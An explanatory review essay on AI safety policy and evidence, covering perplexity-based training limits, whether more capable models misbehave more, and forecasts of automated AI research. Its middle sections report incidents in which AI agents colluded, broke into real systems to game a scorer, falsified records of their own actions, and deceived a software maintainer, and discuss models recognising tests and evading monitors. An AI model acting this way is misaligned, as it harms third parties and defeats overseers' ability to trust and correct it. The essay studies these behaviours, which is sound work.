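Lower compute requirements for training are also a problem for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large collections of chips. As backslashN explains, one such proposal, Plan A, would let everyone share algorithmic advances, on the theory that only monitored facilities would have enough compute to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers assumed, unmonitored facilities could become dangerous sooner.

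Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are three times as efficient. If so, a secret project would still need about 10^26 operations to match it, which would take the same 10,000 A100s a year. Another year of sixfold progress would cut the number of A100s to about 1,700.

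## Whether one measured number can mark a dangerous level

A limit on training compute goes out of date as algorithms improve. A limit on the result of pretraining would avoid part of this problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). AI companies would measure how well their models predict text and agree not to pass certain scores until they got better at monitoring AI.

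### How to calculate log-perplexity

When a language model predicts the next token, it gives every possible token a probability. Log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

where N is the number of tokens in the text, p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first one, and so on. Suppose that a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the log-perplexity is their average, 1.39. The perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

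Predicting text well often requires some understanding of its subject. A model can't reliably predict the next line of a proof without following the proof, or the next line of a program without working out what the program is for. Pachocki argues that the many techniques developers use mostly harness intelligence that comes from a single process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. He also calls the predictor a compressor, because a program that predicts a text well can store it in less space. On this view, better prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities.

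The link between prediction and ability is not exact, because log-perplexity rewards confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower perplexity. For example, a model that gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right but is always 60% confident in its answers has a log-perplexity of 0.55. A model that gets 80% right and is always 80% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.50, which is better because lower is better.

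### Limits at unknown abilities

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models. GPT-3.5, from 2022, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. New abilities in hacking and mathematics appeared once log-perplexity fell below 0.8. Extrapolating from this trend, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
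|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | New abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kinds |

He writes that he doesn't know what these further abilities will be, and that developers may not be testing for them today. The proposal therefore includes no prediction of which abilities will appear at which score, and no claim that AI becomes dangerous at 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted where on this scale the existing abilities would fall, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) on Don't Worry About the Vase.

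Predicting this would be hard because log-perplexity is an average over all tokens, and an important ability may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on spotting a subtle flaw in a program. If the probability a model assigns to those tokens rises from 1% to 90%, it has gained a valuable and possibly dangerous skill, but its log-perplexity falls by only 0.00045. That is less than a hundredth of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

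Pachocki proposes his limits in response to this ignorance. Companies would commit to stay above some log-perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, and would then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects current ways of checking models to work less well as models improve, partly because models will more often detect that they are being tested.

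This is a sensible reason to stop and check at intervals. The stopping points don't have to coincide with a dangerous level, but at least one has to come before it. If catastrophe becomes likely when the number falls to 0.72, a limit at 0.70 is too late. If it becomes likely only at 0.50, the same limit could hold back much harmless progress.

### How fast the number is falling

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026, for METR) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

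The evidence for this striking change comes from one company's models and one fixed set of test data. Together, both lines are fitted to about a dozen models, so a single unusual release could change the recent slope a good deal. Cotra and Denain left out a model that OpenAI uses internally, and they discuss what further data would help explain the change.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on LessWrong, that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied its delayed improvements and spare compute within a few months. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks any other explanation has to do better. If gw is right, the average over the whole period may be a better guide to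 the future than the recent slope. METR's two slopes average about 0.05 a year from late 2022 to late 2026, and at that rate a fall of 0.1 takes two years.

Two broader measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and MCI, show no similar break in their trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note of 5 December about this difference. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Log-perplexity tests the prediction of one token at a time, while a model taking a difficult test may write thousands of tokens before it answers. METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research. If the hypothesis is right, the same fall in log-perplexity can bring a large gain in capability at one time and a small one at another, which makes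 it harder to predict what will happen at 0.70.

### Comparing one company with another

A common limit requires scores that mean the same thing at every company. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the error per token.

Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 900 over the passage for each model. If the first model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second divides it into 1,300, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model would seem to have reached Pachocki's window, although it predicts no better than the first.

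Three OpenAI employees replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They seem right about the adjustment, since researchers can divide the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens. Davidmanheim accepts that the proposal allows for this, but objects that other companies shouldn't have to explain why a rule needs adjusting before it is fair to them.

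The same problem can affect a single company's trend. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer produces fewer, longer tokens, an uncorrected comparison would understate the progress between those models.

The choice of test data is a harder problem. OpenAI tests on code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of its training data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that models often meet public test questions during training, so a good score may only show that they have memorised the answers. Private data avoids this, but companies use different private data. When Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, he warned that its values could not be compared directly with OpenAI's, only the slopes, according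 to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article. A common limit would need a common text that none of the developers had trained on, and someone they all trusted to keep it secret.

Toby Ord objected that OpenAI's test consists of code, and that developers have recently emphasized code more in training. Log-perplexity on code could therefore fall faster than a model's general ability rises. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* later measured open-weight models, which anyone can download, on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, and found that the three sets of scores were strongly correlated. This is a good reply for the models Ivanov tested, but it doesn't show how much code affected the recent fall in log-perplexity at OpenAI. Ord also worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits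 that its test set is small.

### What a company can do without lowering the number

Log-perplexity, or loss, measures a base model, so it leaves out everything a model gains in post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Kaplan also cites GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model without o3's training in reasoning. It had a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876, compared with 0.902) but also a lower score (137, compared with 149). A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

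Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. During that time, reasoning models arrived and, according to Epoch AI, capability growth sped up. Someone who watched only the loss would have thought progress had nearly stopped.

Ivanov estimated how much a limit on log-perplexity would slow progress if the limit did not restrict post-training. The study covered 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov adjusted each base model's log-perplexity for its tokenizer, then fitted a formula to predict a finished model's score on the Epoch index from the base model's log-perplexity and the finished model's release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

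At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed log-perplexity was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A gain of 20 points, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on this index, would take about a year and a half at the overall rate and almost three years at the slower one. On these figures, a limit would delay a dangerous ability but not necessarily prevent it.

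Ivanov doubts that the result will transfer neatly to the leading private models, especially under a real limit on log-perplexity. The companies behind these models did not have to keep log-perplexity fixed. A company that did would probably spend more on post-training, so its models might improve faster than the estimate suggests. They might also improve more slowly, if post-training brings diminishing gains without a better base model. Ivanov notes that even halving the rate of progress could be worthwhile if people used the extra time to improve monitoring.

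### How a limit would change incentives

Developers normally want log-perplexity to be as low as possible. A limit on how low it can go would give them a reason to raise the measured value without making the model less capable. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives this as one of his main objections. Kaplan thinks companies could raise the number at almost no cost, for example by changing how they train the model.

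Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it gives some of the actual tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable at everything else. A less obvious trick would be to cut all of a model's probabilities by a tenth and spread that tenth over meaningless tokens. This would raise a log-perplexity of 0.70 to about 0.81, but the model would still rank the sensible tokens in the same order.

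An auditor who could examine the model would probably catch a trick that simple, but not necessarily a change in how the company trained it. Davidmanheim thinks log-perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that a company could easily game it by sabotaging the model's score on a particular set of data. We can't tell from past data how serious this problem would be, because until now no company has had a reason to make its loss look worse.

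Kaplan also worries about companies that obey the limit honestly. If they can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in environments, which are tasks with scored results. An environment that only checks whether a program passes its tests, for instance, may reward a model for tampering with the tests. Anthropic has thousands of environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on pretraining could therefore make a model more inclined to cheat without making it less capable.

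This is a strong objection to limiting log-perplexity alone. It is weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which would base the limits on "perplexity and other measurements". The other measurements could cover reinforcement learning, though he does not specify them in the proposal.

Research would also continue while companies waited at the limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, mentions Anthropic's concern that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models. If a halt lasted two years and algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, each company could train a model as if it had 36 times as much compute when the limit rose, and several new abilities might arrive at once. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, adds that if China stole the unused methods, the agreement would probably end suddenly. He would rather limit compute, or require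 a delay before companies deploy new models. Limits on a company's total compute would at least slow the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

### Several measures together

Kaplan still calls loss "an excellent research tool", because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica notes that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Cotra welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish its figures and considers perplexity a natural measure to track and to set limits on. If a company keeps its test data and method the same, it can use log-perplexity to see whether its pretraining is speeding up. A sudden fall would be a reason to test the new model more thoroughly, and the company would see it before post-training has made the model into an agent.

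But nobody can tell from log-perplexity whether a particular model is dangerous. O'Shei (2026) objects in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that it can't be used to predict what an agent will do with an API key, a code that lets a program use an online service. Filtering the training data can also remove dangerous knowledge while leaving general ability almost unchanged. And a company can give a finished model more permissions without changing its log-perplexity.

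Kaplan therefore proposes tracking loss alongside the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He includes the effect on AI research because he thinks people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others, and to keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers.

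Together, these measures would catch some models that a single measure would miss. Suppose a company had to stop for further checks if a model's loss fell below 0.88 or its capability score rose above 145. GPT-4.5 would cross only the loss limit and o3 only the capability limit, so either limit alone would miss one of them. Separate limits would also work better than an average, which could hide an exceptional ability to evade monitors.

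The additional measures are closer to what makes AI dangerous, but they are harder to carry out. A model that can evade monitoring may be able to hide that ability in a test. Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about how to present the evidence on research speed. With four measures, companies would also have more to argue about when the results conflict, so they would have to agree beforehand on what each result required them to do.

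Somebody would still have to choose the limits. According to oaoage, Kaplan calls the present evidence preliminary and circumstantial, and writes that there is not yet a reliable science of alignment. Without one, companies can't calculate the combination of scores at which catastrophe becomes likely. But they can set limits low enough to leave a wide margin for error, and change them as they learn more from tests and incidents about what the models can do.

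## Whether more capable models behave more dangerously

How dangerous a model is depends on what it tends to do as well as what it can do. If models became more inclined to harm people as they became more capable, that would strongly support the view that advanced AI is dangerous by default. If developers can make models more capable without making them behave worse, danger depends more on design. Evidence on this question grew a good deal in the summer of 2026, when several models attacked real computer systems without permission while companies and a government institute were testing them.

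### Why the risk might grow

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks from misaligned AI, gives three reasons to expect more risk from more capable models in *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*

The first is that models become more likely to be seriously misaligned, by which Redwood means that they strategically deceive their developers and work against them. A model that can reason at length without writing its thoughts down could plan this without its developers seeing, so they would be less likely to notice and train it away. Redwood also expects future gains in capability to come increasingly from methods that make misalignment more likely, such as reinforcement learning on long tasks.

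The second reason is that people will use capable models more, check their work less and give them wider access, because models that work alone are more productive.

The third is that a more capable model is better at causing harm. It could sabotage its developer's work more subtly and would have a better chance of escaping control. Even after escaping, it would have to be very capable to take power from people.

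Only the first reason concerns propensity, and it also partly concerns ability, because hidden reasoning lets a bad tendency survive training. The other two would raise the risk even if every model had the same tendencies. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task out of 100,000 and succeeds in 1% of its attempts. Over a million tasks, it makes ten attempts, and the expected number of successes is 0.1. If people give its successor ten times as many tasks, and it attempts harm at the same rate but succeeds in 20% of its attempts, the expected number rises 200-fold to 20.

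Redwood guesses that the total risk rises steeply as AI becomes more capable. If a company makes no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment, AI that triples the pace of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure is about 5% for AI that speeds up research tenfold, and 25% for AI that can do all the research itself. Redwood calls these numbers very uncertain. It also expects serious misalignment to become plausible well before the overall risk is large, so researchers may have some time to study bad tendencies in models that can't yet do much harm.

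### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were among tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark, and each was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these went on to join the attack.

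The benchmark's designers had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. The agents looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in because they thought the information would be useful and were inclined to help one another. Of the 533 agents that had been communicating for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

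At least a fifth of the agents whose records METR examined showed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded, in small trials. In the cases METR saw, the deception was aimed at the scorer rather than at people. OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat.

The agents' goal was a passing score, and they pursued it by gaining access, hiding evidence and recruiting help, much as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict. Together, they reached milestones that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Ability also mattered, since weaker models with the same goal might have tried something similar, failed, and attracted no attention.

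We can't tell from this incident whether propensity is getting worse, because METR did not compare older and newer models. It also did not study how the behaviour arose in training. The main model involved was unreleased, and OpenAI describes it as highly persistent. Persistence depends partly on propensity, and a developer could presumably train an equally able model to give up sooner.

### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

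The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests leading models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. Claude Mythos 5 had been attempting a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a real software project and deceived the person who maintained it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

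Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the simulation, so the attack might have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the episode in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these, the model usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and against the rules. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

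Järviniemi and colleagues also found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in Mythos 5's reasoning about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task. Mythos 5 argued this way more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain it.

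Greater capability should prevent accidents that happen because a model doesn't understand its situation. It may not prevent accidents in which the model can recognise the danger when asked but doesn't act on it. Six of the seven models in the replay, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

### Eight models compared

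The same team then tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios. In each, the model faced a hard hacking exercise with a stated target, and earlier attempts had failed. Another AI simulated the environment, so the tested model's actions had no real effects. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. The three Claude models listed after Mythos 5 are later releases, and OpenAI's models are in order of release.

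| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The rate rose with each OpenAI release, while at Anthropic it rose sharply and then fell almost to zero. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier report on the OpenAI models, found a similar rise, with rates of 0%, 6% and 29%, though it tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios.

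Anthropic made its own comparison after examining four other incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during the company's tests. In a simulated exercise based on these and other incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The rate also fell in UK AISI's test, but by much more. A model's rate of misbehaviour evidently depends a good deal on how researchers build the test.

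Even the ranking of models by how safely they behave can change with the situation. Anthropic gave different models the records of three incidents and had them choose the next step at a critical moment. Opus 5 always held back in the Mythos 5 incident but almost never did in another, where the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. Mythos 5.1 held back in more than 70% of samples in all three. Because a model may behave well in one situation and badly in another, a single figure is unlikely to capture its propensity for dangerous behavior.

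Studies of milder misbehaviour don't show a steady trend either. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* measures how often models broke the rules of hacking tests to take a shortcut to a goal. Every model tried this at least sometimes, but the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. UK AISI infers that the details of training matter as well as capability. In another set of UK AISI tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as Opus 4.6.

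### Wrong goals and random errors

A model can do harm by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or by acting erratically in ways that serve no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how the balance between these changes with model size and the difficulty of the task. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

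error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance comes from the differences between attempts. Incoherence is variance divided by total error. For example, suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9. But its average answer is correct, so all the error is variance and its incoherence is 1.

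The tests included science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors became. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, but that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point on a curved surface. As these networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

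Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise without the model becoming more dangerous. Suppose a small model's error is 100, with 50 from bias and 50 from variance, and a larger model's is 20, with 5 from bias and 15 from variance. Incoherence is higher in the larger model, at 75% rather than 50%, but both kinds of error are lower. If catastrophe requires a long and consistent plan, this change would be reassuring.

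Hägele and colleagues point out an important exception to the hopeful conclusion. Their tasks had clear right answers, but if developers reward the wrong thing in training, more capable models could become very good at pursuing it, and bias could account for most of the remaining error. The Hugging Face attack looks more like this exception than like an industrial accident, since hundreds of agents spent days pursuing the same unintended aim. Cooperation may even have made them more consistent. Averaging several answers reduced variance in the paper's experiments, and agents checking one another's work might do the same.

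### What could distort the comparison

The fall in attacks by Claude models may partly reflect better recognition of tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the runs in UK AISI's 100 scenarios. Later Claude models considered this much more often, and models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. Suppose two models would each attack in half the runs they took to be real, and never in a run they recognised as a test. If the first recognises 2% of tests and the second 90%, their measured attack rates are 49% and 5%, though they would be equally dangerous in real use.

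A different suspicion, that the surroundings were fake, may have exaggerated the rise in attacks by OpenAI's models, because a model may attack if it expects no real victim. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the increase, but still find the behaviour concerning because Astra sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real, and the attacks broke its instructions whether or not anyone would get hurt.

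Differences in ability can also look like differences in propensity. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, their reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, while Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Astra mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 may therefore have scored 0% because it couldn't find a way to attack, and part of the rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra may be a rise in skill. A lack of skill doesn't explain why the later Claude models attacked less, since they were more capable than the earlier ones.

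Developers also change their training methods between models. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models, and that adding more alignment training to reinforcement learning reduced it on a test kept out of training. Better behaviour in newer models may therefore come from that extra training, which might have improved a less capable model just as much. Anthropic has also added tests based on these incidents to its checks before release. This is sensible, but it makes good results on similar tests less informative about how models will behave in situations nobody has thought of. Its earlier checks had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave, because they had not included an exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution.

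A better experiment would give models of different sizes the same alignment training and compare them in situations they could not distinguish from real use. A developer could also take one model and vary only the alignment training. Both experiments would be difficult, because larger models may respond differently to the same training, and capable models are getting better at recognising realistic tests.

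A rise in reported incidents would not by itself show that more capable models behave more dangerously, because it could also reflect longer tests, more access or better searches. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that people wrongly lump the 2026 cases together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident and UK AISI had done so on purpose. Companies have also searched harder for incidents. Anthropic found its fourth only in August, when it was collecting records for METR, and then searched about 481 million transcripts.

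### Which way the trend points

The evidence does not show that models become steadily more inclined to misbehave as they become more capable. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5, and it attacked less in both UK AISI's test and Anthropic's. Models recognising that they are being tested could explain some of the difference, but Anthropic's finding about alignment training suggests that some of it is real. The OpenAI results are equally strong evidence against the opposite idea, that more capable models naturally behave better. Developers' choices seem to matter more than capability for this kind of misbehaviour.

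Instructions also affect how dangerously a model behaves. In the ten scenarios where Astra attacked most often, adding one sentence saying that anything not listed as permitted was off limits reduced complete attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This supports the view that danger depends on design and surroundings, though an 8% attack rate is still far too high for an agent with access to anything important.

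These results give little evidence about whether more capable models will develop harmful aims of their own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in the four incidents it studied, and OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. This behavior is recklessness and cheating rather than the long-term deception in Redwood's first reason. An agent waiting for a good chance to take power might pass all of these tests. All the models in these incidents were agents working toward a goal, so the results may not apply to systems that only translate or predict.

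The harm a model can do when it misbehaves is rising more clearly than how often it misbehaves. UK AISI points out that cheating could do more harm even if its rate stays the same, because more capable models may find more damaging methods. Recent models are also harder to monitor, and UK AISI warns that its current methods for detecting cheating may become less effective as capability grows.

Total risk therefore rises with capability unless propensity falls fast enough to compensate. In the earlier invented example, propensity would have had to fall 200-fold. UK AISI measured a fall of that size between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, from 60% to 0.3%, while Anthropic measured a fall of less than threefold. If UK AISI's measurement better reflects real use, better training could more than offset a large increase in capability, whereas if Anthropic's does, the newer model could be more dangerous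 despite behaving better.

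## How uneven progress changes forecasts of catastrophe

To forecast when AI might cause a catastrophe, we need to know how fast each dangerous ability is improving and which combinations of abilities would be enough to cause one. Two forecasters who agree on every measurement can still differ by years if they make different assumptions about which combinations are enough.

### The same trends, different dates

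Suppose researchers score AI on two abilities, X and Y, using an index with no upper limit. X is at 60 and gains 20 points a year, Y is at 40 and gains 5, and the danger threshold is 80.

If either ability is enough for a catastrophe, AI becomes dangerous when X reaches 80, after one year. If the danger depends on the average of the two, AI becomes dangerous after 2.4 years, because the average starts at 50 and gains 12.5 points a year. If a catastrophe requires both abilities, AI becomes dangerous only when Y reaches 80, after eight years, by which time X has reached 220.

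When the danger requires both X and Y, faster progress in X doesn't bring it closer. If X started improving twice as fast, AI's average score would rise much faster, but the danger would still be eight years away. If Y's growth rate doubled instead, the wait would fall to four years.

One ability can also speed up the growth of another. Suppose X is skill at AI research, and once it reaches 80, AI can improve Y four times as fast. X reaches 80 after the first year, when Y is at 45. Y then gains 20 points a year instead of 5, so it reaches 80 after 2.75 years in total. The date depends heavily on how much X speeds up Y.

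| Growth of Y once X reaches 80 | Years until both abilities reach 80 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 |
| Doubled | 4.5 |
| Quadrupled | 2.75 |
| Ten times as fast | 1.7 |

Someone who thinks a catastrophe would require many different abilities can therefore still expect it soon, if they also think automated research would quickly produce whichever abilities AI still lacked.

Whether a catastrophe requires several abilities or only one matters just as much for probabilities. Suppose that three abilities each have an 80% chance of reaching a dangerous level by some date, and that they are independent. If a catastrophe requires all three, the chance that AI is dangerous by that date is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. If any one of them is enough, the chance is 99%, because AI would avoid being dangerous only if all three fell short. If the three always reach a dangerous level together instead, the chance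 is 80% in both cases.

Abilities would arrive together if the general factor in test scores came from one underlying ability. A forecaster who thinks three abilities are equally likely to arrive together or independently should put the chance that AI could cause a catastrophe at 66% if all three are required and 90% if one is enough. Whether AI does cause one also depends on what the systems tend to do and what people do to stop them.

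### Forecasts that rely on automated research

The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend heavily on a single ability, skill at AI research. The group tries to predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It also forecasts when AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

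In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly. At that time Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November, all the forecasters thought such a researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

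METR's report on Anthropic, from five days earlier, was the biggest single reason for the change. METR spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica, METR's staff looked at internal test results, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

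Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other developers' models, and METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

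Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large speedup by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
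| Extend the trend in how much people say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far AI automates Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold effect in November | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent because they rely largely on recent data from one company. An error in that data could move several of the dates at once. The first three methods don't allow for AI speeding up its own development any further, which would bring their dates forward. The last method does, but it gives a later date if its runs must also match a smaller, 1.2-fold effect in May.

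The group's own record shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of measure. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with AI 2027, the group's scenario of very fast progress. Measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. Yet by November, AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. If the forecasters are right that this effect will drive everything else, being behind on the other measures matters little.

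### How strong is the evidence of acceleration?

For AI progress to double in speed, researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra points out that capability grows through both more training compute and better methods, and AI assistance speeds up only the methods. Researchers must therefore find better methods perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding them takes compute for experiments as well as labour. If labour and experiments are equally important, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast.

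Cotra then raises the estimate to about tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure of about twelvefold. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, but she thinks that if acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

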